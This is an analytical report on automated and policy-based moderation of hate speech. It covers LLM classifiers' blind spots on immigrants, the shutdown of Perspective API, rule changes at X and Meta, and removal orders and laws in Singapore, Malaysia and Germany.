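Hy4 tended to treat hostility towards immigrants as political opinion. For example, it allowed the sentence "Allowing any more immigrants into government will ruin our country", which it described as legitimate comment on immigration policy. But the sentence is about keeping immigrants out of office, not about how many people a country admits. In June 2026, many Singaporean commenters also defended themselves by saying they were commenting on immigration policy.

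Reasons like these help a moderator see at once that the model has confused a group with a policy. They are weaker evidence of how the model reached its label, since an LLM's explanation often doesn't match its internal workings. Wang and Song sorted the reasons with a program that looks for set phrases, so the count of 22 is approximate.

### When the definition leaves out immigrants

Wang and Song then repeated the test with HateCheck's definition of hate speech in the prompt. The definition lists race, religion, sex, sexual orientation, gender identity, age, disability, pregnancy, family status, and national or ethnic origin, but doesn't mention immigrants or immigration status.

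| Excess missed hate, in percentage points | No definition | With the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Hy4, immigrants | 2.9 | 6.7 |
| Hy4, women | 8.3 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek, women | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| GLM, women | 1.6 | 1.5 |

The definition was meant to make Hy4 more reliable, but with it the model missed 13 hateful sentences about immigrants that it had caught without the definition. The explanation it generated was that "immigrants are not listed among the protected groups in the provided definition". It still caught most of the hate against immigrants.

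This is the study's most important result for anyone concerned with xenophobia, because many real rulebooks, including RabakBench's guideline and most of the platforms' short definitions of hate speech, have the same gap. Human annotators can fill such a gap with common sense or argue about it, but a model that applies the list literally will repeat the omission on every post. The people who wrote the list may never notice.

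Hy4 arguably applied HateCheck's definition correctly. The definition doesn't name immigrants, yet HateCheck counts attacks on them as hateful, so the definition is partly at fault. A reader could also place immigrants under "national origin", as the other models may have done.

The obvious remedy is to add "nationality and immigration status, actual or perceived" to the policy. Wang and Song didn't test this, and their results for women give reason to check that it works. The definition lists sex, but Hy4 and DeepSeek still missed more hate against women than against other groups. Both models' gaps shrank, and the uncertainty is wide enough that the definition could have closed as much as 3.7 points of Hy4's gap or none of it. Wang and Song may therefore go too far in concluding that models follow omissions more strictly than inclusions. A forum would do better to test its own policy on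 a few hundred paired sentences than to assume that naming a group is enough.

### Harmless posts and shared mistakes

The gaps between groups in wrongly flagged posts came mostly from differences in the test sentences. GLM flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about black people, and no more than 3.6% of those about any other group. But 8 of those 13 errors were reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. When Wang and Song compared identical sentences across groups, the excess for black people fell to 3.6 points, and most other groups' gaps largely disappeared. Black users who reclaim a slur still lose their posts, but the solution is a better rule about slurs, since the word "black" itself now seems to cause few errors.

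Models have become much better at handling counter-speech. MiniMax correctly left 84% of HateCheck's sentences that quote hate to challenge it unflagged, wrongly flagging 27 of 173. None of the twelve models that Ng and colleagues tested, all from early 2025 or before, got more than 15% right on the comparable Singlish sentences. However, the two tests are in different languages, and HateCheck has been public since 2021, so newer models may have seen its sentences in training. In some of its errors, MiniMax identified the quotation in its explanation but still flagged the post for repeating it. A policy that explicitly allows such quotations might prevent some of these errors.

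Taking a vote among several models can catch the rest only if the models make different mistakes. All four models mislabelled the same 26 sentences, when chance would have produced about three, so a vote would have repeated those errors. Nearly all of the 26 were insults or threats against a person or a group the benchmark doesn't treat as protected, such as "You are human garbage", which every model labelled hate speech.

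Sending doubtful posts to a human moderator has a similar limit. GLM's confidence scores separated its right answers from its wrong ones well, but 84% of MiniMax's errors came with a confidence of 0.9 or more. Moderators who checked only MiniMax's uncertain verdicts would have missed most of its errors.

The study used short English sentences and models from one country. Hy4's weakness on immigrants is little evidence of how Meta's system performs, but the test costs little to run, and Meta or its Oversight Board could run it in Burmese or Amharic.

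### How much the choice of system matters

Different systems can disagree widely about the same sentence. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared seven systems: the moderation services of OpenAI and the French company Mistral, four general LLMs, and Perspective. A program generated more than 1.3 million sentences about 125 groups, including 20 racial groups and six related to immigration. For each group, it made 7,668 hostile sentences by combining "all" or "some" with an insult and, usually, a call to exclude or harm the group.

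The average score for these hostile sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's service. For hostile sentences about Asians, it ranged from 0.63 to almost 1. These gaps don't translate directly into gaps in what a forum would remove, because the systems flag texts at different scores. OpenAI's service flagged texts that scored above about 0.40, and Mistral's flagged those above about 0.63, so a text that scored 0.5 would count as hate speech under OpenAI's threshold but not under Mistral's.

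Hostility to groups defined by migration scored lower on average than hostility to racial groups (0.69 compared with 0.79), and the scores varied more. This fits the other evidence that tools protect foreigners less reliably than ethnic groups. But some of the difference may come from slurs, which the list of groups included alongside neutral names. Hostile sentences with the worst slur against black people averaged at least 0.81 in every system.

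Scores differed most for slurs in friendly sentences, such as "All [slur] are great people". For slurs against black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave scores of 0.86 to nearly 1, while OpenAI's moderation service gave 0.02 to 0.14. Neither result is plainly wrong, because the sentence could be a clumsy insult or a member of the group praising friends. A forum that uses either service therefore adopts a position on reclaimed slurs, perhaps without knowing it.

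The systems handled harmless sentences better when they contained no slurs. Most gave positive sentences of this kind an average score below 0.02, though Mistral's service and Perspective gave them about 0.1.

Fasching and Lelkes gave the LLMs no definition of hate speech because they wanted to see what each would do by default. Their results therefore apply to forums that ask a model whether a post is hateful and let the model's developer set the standard. A detailed policy should make the models' judgments more similar, but nobody has retested these sentences with one. The models also all date from 2024 or earlier, so the specific scores are out of date. A forum that switches suppliers should still expect its moderation decisions to change, even under the same published rules.

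### What ends with Perspective

Jigsaw will keep Perspective running until 31 December 2026 and won't help users move to another tool. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says Perspective is closing because AI has advanced and "there is now less demand for a standalone tool specific to this area". It adds that various tools inspired by Perspective are available.

Perspective often missed implicit hate and flagged counter-speech, so many forums may be better off with a newer tool. But Perspective was free, covered 18 languages, and responded in about a tenth of a second. A small forum that replaces it with an LLM will have to pay for each post or run its own hardware.

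Researchers lose more from the end of Perspective API. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied the tool. Of these, 83 tested it as a classifier, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 used it to measure online discussion, 29 used it to filter language models' training text, and 18 critiqued it.

Those results were already hard to compare, because Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers or a full record of changes. One team used a later version of Perspective to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a standard collection of text fragments for testing language models. About 10,000 fragments changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. A ranking of 37 language models by toxicity also changed.

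A researcher tracking a forum over the same period could have reported a large fall in toxicity when only the scorer had changed. After the shutdown, nobody can rule this out by rescoring the old posts. For example, Chong and Kwak estimated that 3.2% of comments on r/singapore were toxic in 2021, and researchers can never compare that figure with one for a later year on the same scale.

Some of Perspective's faults will remain unexplained too. It scored one abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and its English equivalent at 0.97. An undocumented limit meant it processed only the first 501 characters of a text, so a long post that turned hostile at the end could pass. Jigsaw never said publicly who the annotators were or exactly how they worked, so outsiders could measure a bias against a dialect but couldn't tell whether it came from the annotators, their instructions or the choice of comments.

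Perspective's errors may also persist in language models after the tool is gone. Google was among the companies that used Perspective to remove "toxic" text before training language models. Because Perspective over-flagged African American English and reclaimed slurs, the filter removed a larger share of these than of other text, leaving the models fewer examples from which to learn how people use them. Researchers then often used Perspective to grade the same models, which hid the damage. Nobody has traced a current model's errors back to the filter, so it isn't known whether it contributed to GLM's flagging of reclaimed slurs in 2026.

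### What a successor would need

Hartmann and colleagues draw up ten requirements for a replacement. The table sets each beside a weakness of Perspective that it would address.

| Requirement | What the successor should do | The weakness in Perspective |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Give every model version a permanent label that researchers can cite | Jigsaw retrained it silently |
| Validity | State what it measures and where that stops applying | Researchers used toxicity scores to measure hate speech |
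| Context | Accept the sender, the target and earlier messages | It scored each text alone |
| Uncertainty | Make the score reflect how far people agree | Its scores assumed that half of all comments were toxic |
| Languages | Report performance separately for each one | The same insult scored very differently in Hindi and English |
| Independence | Use open code, and stay separate from the systems it evaluates | It graded models trained on its own labels |
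| Transparency | Open the model, training data and labelling rules to auditors | Outsiders couldn't trace its biases |
| Legitimacy | Define toxicity with the affected communities and record their disagreements | One definition assumed that all readers react alike |
| Accountability | Undergo independent audits and publish the corrections | Outside studies kept finding biases after Jigsaw had reported one itself |
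| Sustainability | Spread the funding among several institutions | One company paid for it and then withdrew |

It is difficult to build a tool that takes the sender and the target into account, because it needs personal data about the people most exposed to abuse, and *Who Speaks Matters* suggests that LLMs may misuse information about a speaker. Funding is also difficult, because someone has to keep testing the tool as slang changes, while research grants run out after a few years.

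Hartmann and colleagues find that no available classifier meets even the first two requirements together. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data and covers seven languages. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but the company can change the model behind it, so relying on it would repeat the dependence on Perspective. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma let users supply their own definition, but people rarely record which version of a prompt produced which result.

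A forum can fix that last problem itself by saving the model, the exact policy and the date with each decision. A user whose post disappeared could later check whether the policy had mentioned foreigners at all. This requires a model that the forum can download and keep. ROOST, a group that promotes shared safety tools, worked with OpenAI on one such model, gpt-oss-safeguard. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* stresses that nobody can withdraw the model now that it is public.

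Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets so that researchers can compare future tools with it. They have also asked Jigsaw to release the models and the annotators' guidelines before the service closes. Meta set a precedent in 2022 when it handed Dynabench, a testing platform, over to the non-profit MLCommons instead of shutting it down.

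## Looser platform rules and government removal orders

Moderation software enforces whatever rules its owner sets. Since 2022, X and Meta have loosened their rules or their penalties, while governments such as Singapore's and Malaysia's have used or widened their powers over what platforms show.

### How X softened its penalties

*What Are the Politics of a Platform?* (Stray, 2026) reviews what changed at Twitter, now X, after Elon Musk bought it in October 2022. Within days the company stopped removing hateful posts and began showing them to fewer people, a policy it called "freedom of speech, not freedom of reach". It let most suspended users return and disbanded its safety advisory council. Its definition of hate speech hardly changed, except that in 2023 it dropped its restrictions on misgendering trans people.

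The penalties changed much more. Twitter suspended 104,565 accounts for hate speech in the first half of 2022, while X suspended 2,326 in the second half of 2024, about 98% fewer. Twitter had not been strict before the sale either. Tonneau and colleagues identified hateful tweets from one day in September 2022 and found that about four-fifths were still online five months later.

It is harder to tell whether people now see more hate, because outside researchers can count posts but only X has full data on how many people saw them. Using data up to June 2023, Hickey and colleagues found about 50% more hateful posts after the sale than before, and a 70% rise in likes on them. The increase began before the rules changed, and an American boycott of a beer brand that had paid a trans influencer probably caused its highest peak, so Musk's decisions can't explain all of it. Musk published charts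 showing that views of hate speech had fallen, but gave no method or definition. In July 2023 X reported that posts it had labelled hateful reached 81% fewer people than ordinary ones.

Stray points out that hateful posts could have become more common while people saw fewer of them. Suppose the number of hateful posts rose by 50%, and X labelled a share *s* of them, each of which lost 81% of its audience. Total views of hate, compared with the level before, would be

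1.5 × (1 − 0.81*s*).

This equals 1 when *s* is about 0.41, so X would have had to label about two in five hateful posts to keep exposure from rising. X has not published the share it labeled. The rise in likes suggests it was lower than two in five, although the people who still saw hateful posts may have liked them more often.

Checking would be expensive, since access to a sample of all posts with their view counts starts at 42,000 US dollars a month. The European Commission has fined X 120 million euros for three breaches of EU law, including its failure to give researchers access to data.

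### What Meta's new rules say about immigrants and ethnicity

On 7 January 2025 Meta rewrote its hate speech policy for Facebook, Instagram and Threads and renamed it "hateful conduct". Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that Meta was dropping restrictions on subjects such as immigration and gender because people should be able to say on its platforms what they can say on television or in Congress.

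The sentence about migrants in Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy barely changed. The policy lists race, ethnicity and national origin as protected characteristics, but protects "refugees, migrants, immigrants, and asylum seekers" only "from the most severe attacks". The December 2024 version used the same words and also allowed criticism of immigration policies. The new version adds that the most severe attacks are those in "Tier 1", which includes comparing people with animals. A milder insult about "Indians" that breaks the rules may therefore be allowed if the writer says "migrants" instead, even when referring to the same people.

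The text around that sentence changed more. In the new introduction, Meta acknowledges that people sometimes call for exclusion or use insults when discussing subjects such as immigration, and it allows room for such speech. Schneider (2025), in *Meta removes many hate speech protections*, compared the old and new versions for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks companies' terms of service. Meta had deleted a statement that hate speech creates "an environment of intimidation and exclusion", along with every mention of the offline violence it could cause. Seven years earlier, the company had admitted that people used Facebook to incite such violence in Myanmar.

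Meta also deleted some specific bans, including those on calling women "household objects or property" and Black people "farm equipment", according to The Star's *Campaigners fear spike in hate speech as Meta lifts restrictions* (2025). Race is still a protected characteristic, so a moderator could still remove the "farm equipment" insult as a racist attack. Wang and Song's results for immigrants suggest that a model that applies the list literally might not remove it.

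At the same time, Meta narrowed its automatic detection to focus on illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs and fraud. It now relies more on user reports to find less severe violations. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, told Fortune (2025) that this change worried him more than the decision to end fact-checking in the United States, which had attracted most of the attention. Few users may report hostile posts where most members share the hostility, as on some Singaporean sites in 2012. Elsewhere, the first person to report a post may be someone it attacks.

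The Oversight Board criticised Meta in April 2025 for announcing the changes hastily and without publishing an assessment of how they would affect human rights. It also overturned Meta's decisions to leave up three posts from the British riots of summer 2024, which followed a false rumour that a Muslim asylum seeker had killed three girls in Southport. The Board asked Meta to state that its rules forbid serious threats against places as well as people, and to set clear criteria for when accusing a group of serious crimes breaks the rules. It also wanted Meta to study how well Community Notes, which users write and rate, had worked on other platforms before relying on them in place of fact-checkers.

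### Meta's figures on wrongful removals

Meta said it made the changes mainly because it had been removing too many harmless posts. Its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that in December 2024, when Meta was removing millions of items a day, one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes. Meta then switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes while it worked to improve them, raised the thresholds of others, and in some cases required more than one review before a removal. By the end of March 2025, it had halved its mistakes in the United States. In many policy areas, it also acted on less content and found a smaller share of that content before users reported it.

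Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first worldwide figures, with precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. A bug later that year briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put precision in mid-2026 at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so about 9% of Facebook's removals were still wrong. If the earlier estimate of 10% to 20% measured the same thing, the error rate fell by roughly one to eleven percentage points.

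Nine per cent of Meta's removals is also a lot of posts. Users produce hundreds of billions of items a quarter. Meta says it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of them, but that could still mean nearly 200 million wrongful removals for every 200 billion items.

None of this shows how much hate Meta misses. For that, the company publishes prevalence, the share of views that go to posts breaking its rules. In November 2026 a Meta spokesperson said that "the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase throughout 2025", according to Christopher in *Midterms highlight rise in hate speech*. But the rules had changed in January. Suppose views of posts that broke the old rules rose from 30 to 40 in every 100,000. If a quarter of those 40 views went to posts the new rules allowed, Meta would still report 30. Outsiders can't tell whether this happened, because Meta doesn't also publish a figure based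 on the old rules.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the change a trade-off in which Meta would "catch less bad stuff" but take down fewer innocent people's posts. Olivier Boutin, a doctoral student whom Christopher interviewed, described a similar choice between catching 95% of hateful posts while wrongly flagging 1% of the others, and catching 99% while wrongly flagging 5%. He thinks neither is the right answer. The table applies both options to 100,000 posts of which 0.7% are hateful, the average share in the first study by Tonneau and colleagues.

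| Option | Hateful, caught | Hateful, missed | Harmless, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch 95%, wrongly flag 1% | 665 | 35 | 993 |
| Catch 99%, wrongly flag 5% | 693 | 7 | 4,965 |

The stricter option catches 28 more hateful posts and flags 3,972 more harmless ones, or about 142 for each extra hateful post. That seems too many for catching an ordinary insult, but perhaps not for catching a call to burn down a mosque. Meta's decision to treat severe violations differently therefore makes sense in principle. But no tool tested on random tweets is nearly as accurate as either option, so a platform that raises its thresholds will probably let through far more hate than this example suggests.

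Independent figures since the change are scarce and mostly concern politicians. The campaign group CCDH found that violent threats and hate against American politicians on Facebook quadrupled after January 2025. The rise could also reflect a more violent political climate, and it doesn't show whether hostility against ethnic groups or migrants changed.

### An October 2026 test of X

Relying on users' reports works only if the platform acts on them. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate, a think tank in Washington, tested whether X does, using posts that were easy to judge. Its report *X's Enforcement Gaps on Dehumanization and Threats of Violence Against Muslims* (2026) covers 464 posts that US-based accounts published between 10 January and 9 September 2026. The researchers found all of them by entering keywords on X's search page.

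| Content | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dehumanising language, such as "vermin" or "cockroaches" | 194 | 42% |
| Calls to burn mosques | 160 | 34% |
| Calls to kill Muslims | 110 | 24% |

Of the posts, 58% called for violence. None used coded language or disguised spellings to avoid detection, so implicit hate and unfamiliar slang can't explain why they were online. Even a word filter could have flagged "burn the mosques" for a moderator.

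X had left all 464 posts online until the researchers found and reported them. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate describes X's enforcement of its own rules as inconsistent. The group's earlier report, *Anti-Muslim Hate and Incitement Surges Online*, counted 25,348 anti-Muslim posts on X in six days after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. The researchers reported 30 of them, and X removed 11.

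The researchers campaign against hate and chose the posts themselves. A search finds only posts that are still online, so it can't show how many similar posts X had already removed. If X had caught 10,000 calls to burn mosques and missed these 160, the result would have been the same. The test shows that X missed some extremely obvious posts, but it doesn't establish that X misses most of them. It also didn't measure how many people saw the posts, which matters because X's stated policy is to limit a post's reach.

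Other campaign groups have had similar results. CCDH tested X in 2023, and Israel National News reported on a test of Instagram by the Anti-Defamation League, an American group that opposes antisemitism.

| Platform | Reported | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| X, September 2023 | 300 posts | 14% within a week |
| X, early 2026 | 30 posts | 37% |
| Instagram, early 2026 | 253 posts and accounts | 7% |

The rates aren't comparable, because each group chose different material. The second test used only 30 posts, so X's true removal rate for similar posts could plausibly be between about 20% and 56%. The Anti-Defamation League also published its results before a Meta shareholder vote that it hoped to influence.

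The World Jewish Congress made a more useful comparison by also tracking antisemitic posts that nobody in the study reported. Platforms removed about 19% of the reported posts and 18% of the others, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Antisemitic social media content often stays online despite users flagging*. If the two sets of posts were alike, reporting a post had almost no effect on whether it was removed. That would be a serious problem for Meta, which relies on reports for everything it considers less severe.

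### Singapore's order to block 14 posts

On 6 June 2026, Singapore's police ordered YouTube, Facebook and X to block 14 posts about Indians. They told the platforms to "take all reasonable steps to disable access by Singapore users", as South China Morning Post's *Singapore orders social media platforms to block anti-Indian posts* (2026) reports. People abroad could still see the posts.

The police used the Online Criminal Harms Act of 2023, which lets them issue such an order when they reasonably suspect that online activity furthers a crime listed in the act. The listed crimes include stirring up enmity between racial groups. The police don't need a court's approval first, but a recipient can ask them to reconsider the order and then appeal to a tribunal.

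According to AsiaOne's *Videos targeting Indian community 'undermine the very basis of our society'* (2026), the posts used derogatory language about Indians and claimed that they were overrunning Singapore. As evidence, the posts showed crowds in the Little India district, probably filmed at the weekend, when migrant workers have their day off. They also called Singapore's multiracial policy a facade to please the West, said that the growing number of Indian politicians would favour Indian immigrants, and warned that the country would suffer if it distanced itself from China.

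The home affairs ministry said the content had probably started on a platform based in China and then spread to other sites, and it spoke of "malicious efforts to sow discord". But the minister Edwin Tong said there was no evidence of a campaign by another government, and that various foreign internet users had probably made the posts on their own initiative.

Reporters asked Tong whether the order would only draw attention to the posts. He replied that the government had to act anyway because the videos could divide people. The political scientist Chong Ja Ian told Iau in an interview that Indians were "the current target of convenience" and that the posts played on existing prejudices. An order against foreign posts doesn't remove those prejudices, which resurfaced three months later in the comments about the Nepal floods.

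Removal orders also raise a free-speech objection. A claim that Indian politicians will favour Indian immigrants is a racist generalisation, but it is also a claim about the people who govern Singapore. When the state blocks it, readers have to trust officials to separate racism from criticism of themselves. Here the ministry described the posts in some detail, so the public can judge part of its reasoning. The order named only 14 posts, whereas Ferrara's cautious count was more than 3,300 hateful comments from Singapore in 2025, so it can have had little direct effect on how much hostility people saw. Its main effect may have been to show Indian residents, including migrant workers, that the government was on their side.

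### Malaysia's licences and broad offences

Malaysia relies less on orders against individual posts. Since January 2025, it has required social media and messaging services with at least eight million users in the country to hold a licence. The Online Safety Act, in force since January 2026, requires licensed services to reduce users' exposure to harmful content and give them a way to report it. The Act's list of harmful content includes anything that may promote "ill-will or hostility" among the public.

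Such wording could cover the rumour that preceded the violence at Low Yat Plaza, even though the rumour contained no slur. It could also cover an angry complaint about discrimination, because a complaint can make one group resent another. The use of an older communications law shows the danger. That law made it a crime to post offensive material in order to annoy someone, and it could have protected migrants from abuse. In 2021, however, prosecutors used it to charge Heidy Quah, the founder of a refugee charity, over a Facebook post alleging that refugees were living in poor conditions at an immigration detention centre. A court released her the following year because the charge was faulty.

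### South Africa's 30 June deadline

In 2026 a South African movement called March and March demanded that all "illegal" foreigners leave the country by 30 June. Twelve days before the deadline, Fritz and Pillay (2026) wrote in *Does anti-foreigner hatred pay?* that the movement's leaders had avoided openly endorsing violence, but that accounts supporting the movement had openly endorsed it. Users were posting videos naming supposed illegal foreigners, along with unverifiable rumours and lists.

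South Africans had reason to take the deadline seriously. Attacks on foreigners in 2008 killed more than 60 people, about a third of them South African citizens. Mistaking a citizen for a foreigner can therefore be fatal, and a list of names drawn up by strangers is likely to contain such mistakes.

As with the posts about Meareg Amare in Ethiopia, a moderator would need to know about local events, in this case the deadline, to understand why such a list is dangerous. A platform could write a temporary rule against naming alleged illegal immigrants, as it might during a war. But the rule would also affect journalists reporting on deportations and families looking for a missing relative.

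Fritz and Pillay argue that platforms have become "creator economies", in which people earn money from attention, and that posts which provoke fear or anger are often among the most profitable. If they are right, someone who doesn't care about immigration may still post about it for the money. Platforms could stop paying for such posts, which would remove the reward but leave people free to write them. The argument is plausible, but to prove it researchers would need to know what the accounts earned, not just that hostile posts get attention. Only the platforms and the account holders have the earnings figures.

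### Protection, free speech and selective enforcement

People who want stricter moderation point to the harm hostile posts do to their targets. Some targets stop taking part in discussions, so leaving a post up can also reduce the number of people who speak. Supporters of removal also point to violence. In May 2026 two gunmen killed three people at a mosque in San Diego and left a manifesto that repeated conspiracy theories about Muslims and Somalis. After someone threw a firebomb at a Philadelphia mosque in July, investigators linked the suspect to a Facebook account that had discussed using fire to damage mosques. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate cites both attacks as background to its test. The attacks show that some attackers share the ideas in such posts, but not that removing the posts would have prevented the violence.

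Free-speech groups focus first on wrongful removals. FIRE, an American organisation, welcomed Meta's changes, citing the company's own estimate that 10% to 20% of its removals were wrong. EFF, a digital rights group, also welcomed Meta's admission that automated systems had made many mistakes, including some that censored LGBTQ people. It hoped Meta would loosen its rules evenly, not only for controversial American subjects. After reading the new rules more closely, EFF objected that Meta was applying its new standard selectively, particularly by allowing more speech against LGBTQ people. EFF wanted fewer automated removals but opposed a rule that gave some groups less protection than others.

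Muslims and Palestinians make a different complaint about selective enforcement. Khan (2026) argues in *How Hate Frames Target Marginalized Communities and Police Dissent* that rules against hate often silence the people they should protect. Khan cites a 2023 Human Rights Watch report that found Meta had removed posts supporting Palestinians, including messages of mourning. In 2024 Meta employees also described automated systems that took down harmless Arabic posts but flagged almost nothing in Hebrew.

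In Khan's example, Meta might allow "Islam should be eradicated" as an attack on a religion's ideas, but remove "Zionism should be eradicated" as an attack on Jews. The contrast raises a fair question about consistency, but Khan goes too far in claiming that Meta automatically flags any criticism of Zionism. Meta's published rule covers attacks on "Zionists" where the word stands for Jews or Israelis, for instance in dehumanising comparisons, and it allows criticism of the political movement. Moderators or software may still apply that rule too widely.

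The Center for the Study of Organized Hate published both Khan's essay and the test of X, and the two are compatible. A company can remove too many harmless posts by Muslims in Arabic and too few threats against Muslims in English. Looser rules would reduce only the first problem. Better Arabic moderation would also reduce it, without leaving up calls to burn mosques. These users are asking for fewer mistakes of both kinds, which people often miss when they argue over whether platforms should remove more or less.

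The same issue is more serious with government orders, because a person who dislikes a platform's rules can sometimes use another site but can't easily escape a national law. Courts and published reasons make misuse easier to detect, but they don't help much if the law is so broad that a complaint about racism breaks it.

### What happens when posts disappear

Both sides make assumptions about how removal affects people, and few studies have tested them. The most relevant study concerns Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), a 2017 law that required large platforms to remove clearly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint or risk fines of up to 50 million euros.

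Karsten Müller, Carlo Schwarz and Rafael Jiménez Durán examined the law's effects by comparing German towns with many and few Facebook followers of the far-right party AfD. Attacks on refugees fell more in the towns with many followers, where more people had been likely to see the removed posts. This is the pattern to expect if removing posts prevented violence. Posts about refugees also became less hateful. The reduction in attacks was small, at roughly 1% for each standard deviation of far-right Facebook use, a typical difference between towns.

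This is better evidence than a simple before-and-after count, because attacks on refugees were already falling across Germany from their 2016 peak, and a national trend that affected all towns equally would not produce the result. But towns with more AfD followers may also have had more attacks to begin with, so their numbers could have fallen further even without the law. The law had strong penalties and covered all large platforms, so its effects are weak evidence of what Singapore achieves by blocking 14 posts, or of what would happen in a country where officials or soldiers organise the violence.

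In an experiment published in 2025, George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues tested how hiding toxic posts affects individual users. They recruited people who installed a browser extension, then hid these posts from a random half of them on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks.

Hartmann and colleagues note in their review of Perspective that the people with cleaner feeds spent less time on the sites and saw fewer advertisements. These people also wrote less toxic posts, which suggests that people partly copy the tone of what they read.

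The result is relevant to Fritz and Pillay's argument because a platform that hides toxic posts may lose advertising income. It doesn't show that hateful posts earn money for the people who write them. Hiding only racist or xenophobic posts could have a different effect. The experiment also changed the feeds of only a few volunteers, while everyone else saw the usual posts. If a platform hid toxic posts from everyone, the effect could be larger, because users would reply to each other's milder posts, or smaller, because some would move to another site.

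Removal may change what people do more easily than what they believe. Magdalena Wojcieszak, a communication researcher whom Christopher interviewed, found that Meta's stricter moderation before the 2020 American election reduced people's exposure to misinformation by 72%, but that this alone did not change their political attitudes or make them less polarised. The study covered misinformation over a short period, not years of hostility towards an ethnic group. It still fits the German findings, since someone who still dislikes refugees can find it harder to recruit others for an attack once the posts calling for one are removed.
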